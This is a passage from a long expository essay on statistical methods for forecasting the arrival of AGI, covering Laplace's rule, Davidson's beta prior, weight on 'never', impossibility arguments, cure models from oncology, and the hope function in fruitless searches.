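With $T = 64$ and $t = 16$ this is 0.8, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is again 20%. In terms of the gamma distribution, the formula has $\alpha = 1$ and a starting $\beta$ of zero. A $\beta$ of zero means no initial scepticism, so the new rule solves the problem of units but keeps the optimism about early years. Sevilla and Erdil describe their fix as adding one "virtual success", an imaginary success that the forecaster counts along with the real results. They acknowledge the optimism and warn that the fix gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

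They add that the rule is safe once there is enough evidence to outweigh the prior. For events that recur, this can happen fairly quickly. Using only the last three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, the $1/\lambda$ prior gives a 38% chance of none in the next seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. Using fourteen earthquakes since 1906, and yearly trials for Laplace's rule, the figures are closer, at 44% and 40%. AGI has not yet arrived, so its forecasters can count only years without it. Seventy such years would outweigh initial scepticism equivalent to ten years without AGI, but not scepticism equivalent to three hundred.

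Fallenstein and Mennen had already used a Pareto distribution in 2013 to forecast when a clear path to AGI would appear. They compared that moment to a plane starting to taxi to the runway, according to *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Anyone who uses their distribution for AGI itself will therefore predict AGI too early, by the time it takes to get from a clear path to AGI.

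They argued that people should emphasize short-term strategies more under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed distribution with the same median. Suppose the event hasn't happened in fifty years and the median further wait is also fifty years. With $\alpha = 1$, a Pareto distribution gives a one in six chance that the event comes in the next ten years. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of twenty years gives about 2%. The Pareto distribution also gives a one in six chance of waiting more than 250 years, which the normal distribution practically rules out.

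Davidson objects to using a pure Pareto distribution from the start, because it treats all timescales alike. If thirty failed years leave a 50% chance of success in the next thirty, then one failed year must leave a 50% chance of success in the next one. He finds this reasonable after a very long wait, when the failures have become the main reason for doubt, but not in 1957.

### Davidson's beta prior

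Davidson keeps Laplace's trials but replaces the uniform distribution over $p$ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. The forecaster begins with $v$ virtual successes and $u$ virtual failures. The estimated chance of success is always the share of successes among all results, real and virtual. At the start this is $v/(v+u)$, the first-trial probability, which he writes as $1/N$. After $n$ real failures it becomes

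$$\frac{v}{v+u+n} = \frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the left-hand side by $v$ gives the right-hand side. Laplace's rule is the case with $N = 2$ and $v = 1$. The formula is also the Lomax hazard rate $\alpha/(\beta+t)$, with $\alpha = v$ and $\beta = vN$, so this prior is in effect the gamma model with time counted in whole trials. Unlike Laplace's rule, it lets the forecaster give the first trial a low probability of success.

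An example from Davidson shows why the starting estimate matters so much. Two travellers arrive in an unfamiliar country and see no rain for ten days. With one virtual success, the traveller who started with a 1/2 chance of rain each day now gives it 1/12. The other started at 1/50 and now gives it 1/60, a small change because this traveller already expected a dry country.

Likewise, with one virtual success, each year without AGI lowers the estimate by a fraction roughly equal to the estimate itself. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1/10 chance of arriving in a given year lowers that chance by about a tenth if it doesn't arrive, while one who starts at 1/1000 lowers it by about a thousandth. The table shows the effect of the 64 years without AGI up to 2020, counting from 1956 and using one virtual success.

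| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Fall | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 97% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 56% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 18% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 1/3064 | 2% | 0.52% |

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from how long comparable things have taken. His main comparison is with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures this list leaves out, he gets a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The rarity of developments that transformed work and society suggests an upper limit of 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AGI the least, suggest about 1/170.

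He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The chance of AGI by 2036 differs by a factor of six between the two ends of the range.

### Choosing the number of virtual successes

The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. For someone who starts at 1/100, a hundred failures lower the yearly chance to 1/110 with ten virtual successes, 1/200 with one, 1/300 with a half and 1/1100 with a tenth. Davidson picks the number by asking which of these updates looks reasonable. Even if the true chance were 1% a year, a hundred failures in a row would have a probability of only 37%, so they ought to lower the estimate further than 1/110, but they are not surprising enough to lower it to 1/1100. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

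This number is the $\alpha$ in Finkelstein and Esaulova's result. It sets the shape of the prior density near a rate of zero, which determines the forecast after a very long wait. As the rate approaches zero, the density grows without limit if $\alpha$ is below 1 and falls to zero if $\alpha$ is above 1, in which case the forecaster regards extremely low rates as very unlikely. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 assigns a 3% chance to AGI taking more than 10,000 years with one virtual success, and a 12% chance with half a virtual success.

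Over shorter periods, the number of virtual successes chosen within Davidson's range matters much less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, reducing the number from one to a half lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it lowers the chance from 8.9% to 6.4%.

### Mixing several priors

A forecaster who finds several first-trial probabilities plausible may divide belief among them. The result is again a mixture prior, but each component is now itself a beta prior, whose yearly chance falls with every failure. Proschan's theorem covers this case, so the mixture's yearly chance must fall too.

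Davidson starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. With one virtual success, these priors assign probabilities of 12%, 61% and 94% to no AGI by 2020. Updating on that outcome with Bayes' rule changes the weights to 7.4%, 36% and 56%. From 2020, the chances of AGI by 2036 under the three priors are 18%, 8.9% and 1.5%. Their average is 5.4% with the updated weights, but would be 9.5% with the original equal weights.

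The larger figure comes from an incomplete update, in which the forecaster updates each prior on the 64 failures but does not change the weights on the priors to reflect how well each predicted those failures. Davidson says he first thought that updating the weights was optional, but then found that leaving them fixed leads to contradictions.

He shows this with a button that might make a popping sound. One theory says that each press has a 50% chance of making the sound, another says that no press ever will, and Alex gives each theory a weight of 50%. If Alex never changes the weights, he gives every press a 25% chance, and so a 58% chance that at least one of the first three makes the sound. This contradicts his belief that there is a 50% chance the button can never make it.

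Updating the weights matters most when the priors differ widely and some of them are optimistic. With equal weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, updating lowers the chance by 2036 only from 5.2% to 4.4%. With 1/1000 and 1/10,000, it lowers the chance from 0.82% to 0.80%, because 64 failures were very likely under both of these two priors and so the failures are weak evidence about which is better.

### What the 2021 estimate implied about failure so far

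In his 2021 report, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, given none by the end of 2020, with a range of 1% to 18%. His central case mixed priors that counted trials in calendar years, research effort and computing power, with a small weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. He also calculated that ruling out AGI by 2025 would lower the 2036 figure to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain.

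Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to rule out probabilities above 15% for 2036, but does not justify ones below 5%. In the formula $1/(N+n/v)$, with one virtual success, 64 failures add 64 to the denominator whatever the forecaster's starting value of $N$. A forecaster at 1/1064 in 2020 therefore started at 1/1000, because of doubts that predate the field. Someone who thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely may well be right, but the record of failure accounts for very little of that view.

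The conclusion depends on the number of virtual successes. With a tenth of a virtual success, the same 64 failures would add 640 to the denominator, and a forecaster who started at 1/100 would give only a 2.0% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson allows that an update this large might be reasonable for someone who knew at the start that AGI would be either very easy or very hard, but he doesn't think the outside evidence supports that belief.

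The forecaster with the 40/40/20 weights held something close to it, and their yearly chance fell from 4.4% to 0.51% in seventy years. Under a beta prior with the same starting chance and one virtual success, it would have fallen only to 1.1%. Matching the larger fall would take about 0.4 virtual successes, slightly below Davidson's range. So two people can agree on the yearly chance in 1956 and on everything that has happened since, and still differ by a factor of two today, because one thought middling difficulty more likely.

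### Objections to the framework

Joe Halpern, an academic who reviewed Davidson's report, doubted that a single probability measure is a good way to represent uncertainty this deep. A single measure requires the forecaster to give every event an exact probability, even when the evidence doesn't support that precision. One alternative is to keep a set of priors and update each separately. A forecaster who accepted every first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 would then report a range of 1.5% to 8.9% for the chance of AGI by 2036.

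Davidson's low and high estimates give readers some of this information, and he stresses that they depend on highly subjective judgements. If the priors in a set have no weights, the forecaster can't shift belief towards those that best predicted the record. A set containing 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 would give a range from 1.5% to 18% for 2036, but the 18% comes from a prior that gave the field only a 12% chance of reaching 2020 without AGI. Halpern's doubt is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but it doesn't affect the direction of the update, because every prior in the set gives a lower yearly chance after each failure.

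Another worry is that the method would give a sizeable probability to almost anything people have tried and failed to do, such as turning lead into gold. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different, because alchemists started much earlier, no serious scientific field now has their goal, and the chance that the goal is impossible would deserve more weight. This seems right, but it means that avoiding silly forecasts depends on the judgements behind the inputs, not on the formula.

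The idea of a "first trial" also invites the complaint that it is meaningless. Nobody in 1956 made a separate attempt at AGI that could have come up heads or tails, and AI research is not a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success. In Appendix 12 of his report, Davidson answers that the forecaster can do without trials altogether. The framework produces a probability distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will need, and one can take that distribution as the starting point. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives in the $n$th unit of effort is approximately

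$$P(n) \approx \frac{u}{(u+n)^2}$$

where $u$, previously the number of virtual failures, is now just the median amount of effort required. A first-trial probability of 1/300 becomes the claim that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years, and a 25% chance within the first hundred. People can argue about those claims without imagining any trials, and changing the unit from years to months leaves them essentially the same.

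Davidson admits that without the assumption of repeated trials, this reply gives no particular reason to prefer this family of distributions over others. He argues that the choice of family matters little, because the results depend mainly on the forecaster's view of how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast research inputs will grow. If those stay fixed, he expects another reasonable distribution to change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. He supports this with a few alternative models but does not claim to have proved it.

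He makes an exception for people who think they know a date by which AGI will very probably have arrived. The distribution has such a long tail that it can match their belief only by making early arrival very likely. For example, if the prior has one virtual success, someone in 1956 who was 90% sure of AGI within a century would have had to give it an even chance of arriving by about 1967.

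## What weight on "never" does, and how it grows

Davidson's beta prior spreads belief over every yearly chance of AGI between 0 and 1 but puts no weight on a chance of exactly zero. A forecaster who uses only this prior is therefore certain that AGI will eventually arrive if research continues, and stays certain however many years pass without it.

Laplace's rule has the same property. After $n$ failures, the rule gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+z+1)$ that the next $z$ trials all fail too. If 2026 ends without AGI, all 71 calendar years from 1956 to 2026 count as failures. The probability that the next 72 years all fail is then one half, and the probability that the next 10,000 all fail is 0.7%. This probability approaches zero as $z$ grows, so the rule gives zero probability to "AGI never arrives", which requires every later trial to fail.

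A smooth prior gives any single point zero probability, because probability under a density is an area and a point has no area. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero.

Philosophers faced this problem long before AGI when they asked how observations support general laws. In 1847 Augustus De Morgan considered a law that had held in 100 cases, with 1,000 still to check. Laplace's reasoning gave odds of 1,000 to 101 against the law holding in all of those, which De Morgan called "at variance with all our notions". The philosopher C. D. Broad reached a similar result in 1918 for an urn with a fixed number of balls. If the first $m$ balls out of $n$ are all black, the probability that the whole urn is black is only $(m+1)/(n+1)$. According to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), people at the time saw this as a serious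 setback for attempts to justify induction by probability.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2024) gives a modern example, Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked about two billion billion even numbers without finding an exception, yet Laplace's uniform prior still gives the conjecture zero probability.

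### A lump of probability at zero

The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed fixing this in 1932 by assigning some probability to the general law itself and spreading only the rest smoothly. For AGI, the law is that every trial fails. The prior puts weight $k$ on a yearly chance of exactly zero and spreads the other $1-k$ evenly over all chances from 0 to 1.

If the chance is zero, $n$ failures in a row are certain. If it is not, their probability is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all values of $p$:

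$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{never} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{k}{k + \frac{1-k}{n+1}} = \frac{k(n+1)}{k(n+1)+1-k}$$

Haldane himself chose $k = 1/2$, which simplifies the expression to $(n+1)/(n+2)$. With his lump, the probability that all future trials fail is therefore the same as the probability Laplace's rule gives for failure on the next trial alone.

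The chance of success on the next trial also falls much faster than under Laplace's rule. It equals the probability that AGI is possible, times Laplace's $1/(n+2)$:

$$\frac{1-k}{(n+2)(kn+1)}$$

With $k = 1/2$, the chance of AGI next year is $1/(n+2)^2$. After 71 failures, that is about 0.02%, compared with 1.4% under Laplace's rule. Haldane's paper has 1 instead of $1-k$ in the numerator, which Wagenmakers and colleagues take to be a misprint. With 1 in the numerator, someone certain that AGI is impossible would still give it a positive chance next year.

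Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had argued that general laws should have their own prior probability, and in 1933 Jeffreys published a similar rule. It divided belief equally between "all", "none" and "some". His later version, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes it, gives the two extreme cases a combined prior probability of $2k$. For AGI, one failed year rules out "all", so of the two extreme cases only "none", in which AGI never arrives, affects later forecasts.

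Haldane's formula gives extreme answers when applied directly to AGI. With $k = 1/2$, 71 years without AGI raise the weight on "never" to 98.6%, and even a starting weight of 1% grows to 42%. These results come from the smooth part of the prior, not from the lump on "never". The smooth part gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year and only a 1/72 chance of not arriving within 71 years. How fast the weight on "never" should grow therefore depends on how easy the forecaster thought AGI would be if it was possible at all.

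### Davidson's figures, brought up to the end of 2026

Davidson combines a 20% starting weight on "AGI is impossible" with his beta prior, which allows a low first-trial probability $1/N$. With one virtual success, the probability of $n$ failures if AGI is possible is

$$S = \frac{N-1}{N-1+n}$$

and the weight on never becomes $k/(k+(1-k)S)$. In terms of odds, $n$ failures multiply the starting odds on never by $1/S$, which is $1+n/(N-1)$. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, it takes 299 failed years to double those odds. At 1/10 it takes nine.

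The table gives Davidson's figures for 64 failures, and figures for 71 failures calculated with the same formula. The last two columns give his probability, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036.

| First-trial probability | Weight on never, 64 failures | Weight on never, 71 failures | AGI by 2036, starting with 0% on never | AGI by 2036, starting with 20% on never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
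| 1/300 | 23% | 24% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 30% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 38% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 54% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 69% | 18% | 5.9% |

Seven more failures hardly change the weights, even in the bottom row. A forecaster who started at 1/10 raised the weight on never from 20% to 31% over the first seven years of research, when AGI seemed likely to arrive at any moment if it was possible. By 2020, the same forecaster thought that if AGI was possible, its yearly chance was about 1/74 and there was about a 91% chance that seven more years would pass without it. The forecaster learned little from those years because failure was no longer surprising. This isolated forecaster counts only failures, while someone who has followed AI since 2020 has learned much more.

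In the last column, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises with the first-trial probability until about 1/50, then falls. This chance is the probability that AGI is possible multiplied by the probability that it arrives by 2036 if it is possible. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 increases the probability of arrival, if AGI is possible, from 12% to 18%, but lowers the probability that AGI is possible from 63% to 33%. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the weight on "never" would have reached 94% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 1.1%.

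Davidson considers updates this large implausible. He treats them as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and slight evidence against those above 1/100. This is a reasonable check on one's inputs, since few people would accept that the record since 1956 makes AGI probably impossible. The update itself is still correct, because a person who believed in 1956 that AGI would come within a couple of decades or not at all should now be fairly sure it will not come.

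For first-trial probabilities nearer Davidson's central value, adding "never" may matter even less than the table suggests. Suppose a forecaster chose 1/300 because it gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years. If the forecaster then assigns 20% to "never", only 80% is left to produce that 25%, so the first-trial probability has to rise to about 1/221. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 4.0%, close to the original 4.2% and well above the 3.2% in the table. Davidson notes that his table may overstate the effect for this kind of reason.

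The weight on "never" also grows less if counting starts later, because there are fewer failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight would reach 24% by the end of 2026 when counting from 2000, compared with 30% when counting from 1956.

### Different ways for AGI never to arrive

So far, never has been a single hypothesis with a yearly chance of zero. People who say that AGI will never arrive can mean quite different things:

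- **It is physically impossible.** No artificial system could do what human minds do.
- **It is intractable.** Such a system could exist, but finding it would take more data, computation or ingenuity than anyone will ever have.
- **It is unaffordable.** People could build it, but it would always cost more than paying humans to do the same work.
- **Something prevents it.** A law, a catastrophe or a loss of interest ends the research before it succeeds.

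If AGI is impossible or intractable, every year is certain to pass without it, so each such year raises the probability of both hypotheses by the same proportion. The same is true of permanent unaffordability under Davidson's definition of AGI, which requires a program to cost no more than a human. If a forecaster's 20% on "never" consisted of 5% impossible, 10% intractable and 5% unaffordable, then at a first-trial probability of 1/300 these would rise to about 6%, 12% and 6% by the end of 2026. The forecaster needs other evidence to tell the three apart. For example, an expensive program that could do every human task would refute the first two and leave unaffordability open.

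The update is different for hypotheses in which AGI is prevented, because nothing has yet stopped AI research for good. For example, "AGI is fairly easy, but governments will ban it in 2040" predicts the years up to 2026 no better than "AGI is fairly easy", so both lose weight at the same rate. Under the ban hypothesis, the yearly chance of AGI is above zero until the ban and zero afterwards.

Years without AGI affect the probability of prevention indirectly, because they suggest a harder problem, which leaves more time for research to end permanently. Suppose the fast and slow components from the earlier example, with yearly rates of 10% and 1%, both face a constant 0.5% yearly risk of this happening. If the two risks are independent, the probability that prevention comes before AGI is 0.5/10.5, or about 5%, on the fast component and 0.5/1.5, or about 33%, on the slow one. With equal starting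 weights on the two components, the overall probability is about 19%. After seventy years without AGI or prevention, nearly all the weight is on the slow component, and the overall probability has risen to about 33%.

If a ban did come, the forecaster would learn nothing from later years about how hard AGI is to build. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's report, counts a calendar year as a trial only if it contains sustained research effort. If researchers gave up, there would be no more trials to update on.

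According to the supplement, the fact that trials keep happening is also mild evidence against "never". Serious scientists would probably not continue AI research for long if it were a non-starter, so a long run of trials suggests that AGI, or something near it, is a promising goal. This argument should carry some weight, though alchemists also continued for centuries without reaching their goal.

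### Arguments for impossibility and intractability

Years of failure are weak evidence about whether the weight on "never" should be large. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, all 71 years of failure multiply the odds on "never" by only 1.24, which raises a weight of 1% to 1.2% and a weight of 90% to 92%. Arguments for and against impossibility can change the weight much more.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the strongest version of the claim, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and never settles into a fixed range of states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce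 what they do, however fast the computer.

The formal argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average along one long history equals the average across all possible histories, so past data are a reliable guide to the future. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. They argue that human behaviour and its environment are also non-ergodic, and far less regular than this gamble. A machine-learning system that performs well on its training data is therefore not guaranteed to perform well later, because the later data come from a different distribution.

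An obvious reply is that the brain already does everything AGI would have to do. The supplement to Davidson's report calls the brain an existence proof of a generally intelligent system, though it adds in a footnote that non-biological general intelligence might still be impossible. A more ambitious reply uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate it.

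Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical, but they answer that the principle is a conjecture and is useful only to someone who already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying about $10^{26}$ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can measure. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

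The point about measurement is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to AGI in general, because engineers may not need to copy a brain. The last point seems to support the opposing view, since a person's life is also just one history, and people also learn from a limited past before facing a different future. A simulated worker who did the job as well as the original would count towards AGI even if nobody could predict what it would do next. And the lack of a guarantee that a system will cope with new situations doesn't prove that it can't.

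Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence from AI benchmarks. They cite a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. Leaked solutions inflate scores, while tests that reject correct answers lower them. Bad benchmarks can weaken the case that AGI is close, but they are not evidence that it is impossible.

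*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, claims a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Its abstract concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions. She can sample pairs of situations and human behaviours, and must find a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour somewhat more often than chance.

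Their proof links her task to a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The problem is to decide, from labelled examples, whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does much better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method of learning, she could solve this problem by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. No efficient method can solve the problem, so she can't have one.

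Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof changes the problem halfway through. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A human chess player's moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. The proof instead assumes a method that works on any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. It therefore shows that some distributions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

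He supports this by arguing that the proof has absurd consequences. You could replace "AGI" throughout with "image recognition in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, and the mathematics would be the same. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also show that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

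One possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough, because people with limited working memory usually write down the intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. A proof would also have to allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit the task, as those of convolutional networks suit images.

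Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is tractable. Evolution produced human intelligence with finite resources, but over a period that no research programme can match, so the brain is better evidence against physical impossibility than against intractability. Since neither of the two impossibility arguments works as a proof, a weight of 10%, 20% or much less on "never" seems defensible.

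### Patients who have not yet relapsed

Medical statisticians have a long-standing version of the problem of telling "never" from "not yet". After a cancer treatment, some patients will never relapse. Others will relapse but have not done so yet. Since work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952, statisticians have used cure models to estimate the size of the first group. The basic model is

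$$S(t) = c + (1-c)\,S_u(t)$$

where $c$ is the share of patients whom the treatment has cured and $S_u$ is the survival curve of the rest. This is the AGI forecaster's mixture with $c$ as the starting weight on never.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to 261 adults with acute myeloid leukaemia. Over 7.3 years of follow-up, 174 patients died, relapsed or failed to reach remission, with the last of these events after 4.6 years. The survival curve then stayed flat at about 33%, and the fitted model put the cured share at 32%. When the researchers cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling. An observer at that point would have had little reason to believe in any particular cured share, or in a cured group at all.

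The model needs what statisticians call sufficient follow-up, meaning that the study must continue past the latest time at which an uncured patient could have an event. Otherwise, patients who remain well at the end may be cured or may be slow to relapse, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe these cases as "observationally indistinguishable". In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) report that short follow-up often leads to overestimates of the cured share, and they warn that even a plateau can mislead because it may appear before a group of late relapses.

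The strict condition assumes a definite date after which nobody relapses. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) calls this unrealistic, and a common approach requires only that few uncured patients remain. One test, by Selukar and Othus, divides the estimated share of uncured patients who are still event-free by the share of all patients who are. Follow-up counts as sufficient if this ratio is below 0.05. In the leukaemia study, the ratio was 0.006.

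For AGI, with a 20% starting weight on never and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same ratio is 0.95 after 71 years. If AGI is possible, there was an 81% chance that it would not have arrived by now, so most of the chance of its arrival would still lie in the future. Even with a first-trial probability of 1/10, the ratio is 0.39. As a follow-up period, seventy years of AI research is comparable to the first few weeks of the leukaemia data.

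Cancer researchers also calculate a "time to cure". One definition, which Silva-Resende and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper, is the earliest time at which a patient who is still well has a 95% probability of belonging to the cured group. That probability is $c/(c+(1-c)S_u(t))$, the same formula as the weight on never. Under Davidson's prior, with a first-trial probability of $1/N$ and a 20% starting weight on never, that weight reaches 95% after $75(N-1)$ failures. This takes 675 years at a first-trial probability of 1/10, 7,425 years at 1/100 and 22,425 years at 1/300.

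All these calculations assume that the forecaster knows the shape of $S_u$. If the shape is also uncertain, a very slow hypothesis can replace never with little effect on short-term forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both put 80% on a first-trial probability of 1/300. The first puts the other 20% on never, and the second puts it on a first-trial probability of 1/10,000. After 71 failures, the record favours the first forecaster by a factor of 1.002. The first then gives AGI a 2.01% chance of arriving in the following ten years, and the second gives it 2.04%. It would take about 12,000 years of failures for the record to favour the first forecaster by two to one. Yet the first gives AGI a 76% chance of ever arriving, while the second is certain that it will arrive if research continues.

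### A study with one patient

The leukaemia researchers could estimate the cured share because other patients relapsed. From the timing of 174 events, they learned how quickly uncured patients tend to relapse, and so how unusual it would be for one to go seven years without relapsing. AGI forecasters can't make the same estimate from their data, because they have only one case to observe and AGI has not arrived in it.

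With one patient still well at time $t$, the probability of the data is $c+(1-c)S_u(t)$. This reaches its maximum of 1 if $c=1$, meaning the patient is certainly cured, or if $S_u(t)=1$, meaning an uncured patient could not have relapsed yet. In the second case $c$ can take any value, so the data can't provide an estimate of the cured share, and any figure a forecaster gives must come from the prior. Even with hundreds of patients, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues advise using cure models to describe proportions in a population, not to classify individuals.

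Other ambitious research goals could serve as comparison cases for AGI, but no field is old enough to show how often success comes after seven hundred years. The goals that researchers have not yet reached raise the same question as AGI, since each may be either slow to achieve or impossible.

When the event includes death, no patient is literally immune, so oncologists take "cured" to mean that the risk has become negligible. AGI forecasters can similarly use "never" to mean "too slow to matter over the forecast period". Davidson does this to some extent. He raised his weight on impossibility to cover the view that AGI needs so many independent breakthroughs that a century of effort had almost no chance of producing it.

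This shorthand does little harm in a forecast to 2036, or even 2100, but it limits what we can learn from the forecast about the longer term. Surveys that ask for the probability of AGI before 2100, for example, don't distinguish respondents who expect it in 2300 from those who think it impossible. No number of years without AGI can refute "very slow", although its arrival would immediately refute "never".

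## When the yearly chance rises before it falls

Proschan's theorem guarantees that a forecaster's yearly chance of AGI never rises, but only if none of the component rates rises over time. If one does, the yearly chance can rise through many years without AGI, even as the forecaster becomes less confident that AGI will ever arrive.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives an everyday example. You are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts letters in your desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing.

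Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a page on a mathematics website, gives a quick way to work out the chances. Each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the 20% for "somewhere else" is worth two more drawers. Imagine that the desk has these two extra drawers and that both are locked. After $k$ empty drawers, $10-k$ drawers remain, all equally likely, and you can open $8-k$ of them. So

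$$P(\text{next drawer}) = \frac{1}{10-k}, \qquad P(\text{in the desk}) = \frac{8-k}{10-k}$$

The chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. Meanwhile, the chance that it is in the desk at all falls from 80% to 67% and then 33%.

People can feel both changes at once. Falk and Lipson's chapter describes a geneticist who was examining fruit flies one morning while waiting for a possible call from his dean between ten and eleven. He had to put each batch of flies to sleep, and they would wake and escape if the phone interrupted him. By half past ten he was right to think the dean less likely to call, and also right to be more nervous about starting another batch.

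A rising chance doesn't mean the later drawers were better bets at the outset. In a Graham Greene story, six guests take turns to pull a Christmas cracker from a barrel, and one cracker may contain a bomb. One guest pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. If there is a 50% chance that the bomb is real, each guest has the same one-in-twelve risk before anyone pulls a cracker. The last guest's risk rises to one in seven only after the other five have survived.

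### How people answer the desk problem

Falk and colleagues tested 61 students, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and the rest in their last year of high school. Each student answered one question about the desk and one about a bus. In the bus problem, tourists arrive at a stop at 11:30 p.m. in a city where 60% of routes still run that late. If their route is still running, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. One question was about the next drawer or interval, and the other was about the whole search. Students gave numbers for one question, and for the other said only whether the chance had gone up or down.

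Thirty-five students gave a falling long-term chance and 27 gave a rising short-term chance, but only 12 got both directions right. No student gave a fully correct set of numbers.

Two mistakes accounted for 81 of the 122 answers. Some students kept the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, and one wrote: "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10%, so they lowered the chance for the desk to 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers. Falk and colleagues suggest that students treated the probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour. The students had taken some statistics, and several seemed anxious to avoid the gambler's fallacy of expecting past tosses of a fair coin to affect the next one. That fallacy doesn't apply here, because an empty drawer is evidence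 about where the letter is.

The locked drawers helped. Of 54 new students given a picture of a ten-drawer desk with two drawers locked, 18 answered correctly. In a survey of another 109 students, in Jerusalem, 44% got the long-term chances right and 67% the short-term ones. But none of these 163 students then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. To use the trick there, they would have had to imagine a bus certain to come by 12:20 and tourists who would give up at midnight.

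These were written answers, so they don't show how long the students would have kept searching a real desk. But they suggest that people shouldn't trust their intuitions about long waits much, even when the arithmetic is easy.

### Drawers and coin tosses

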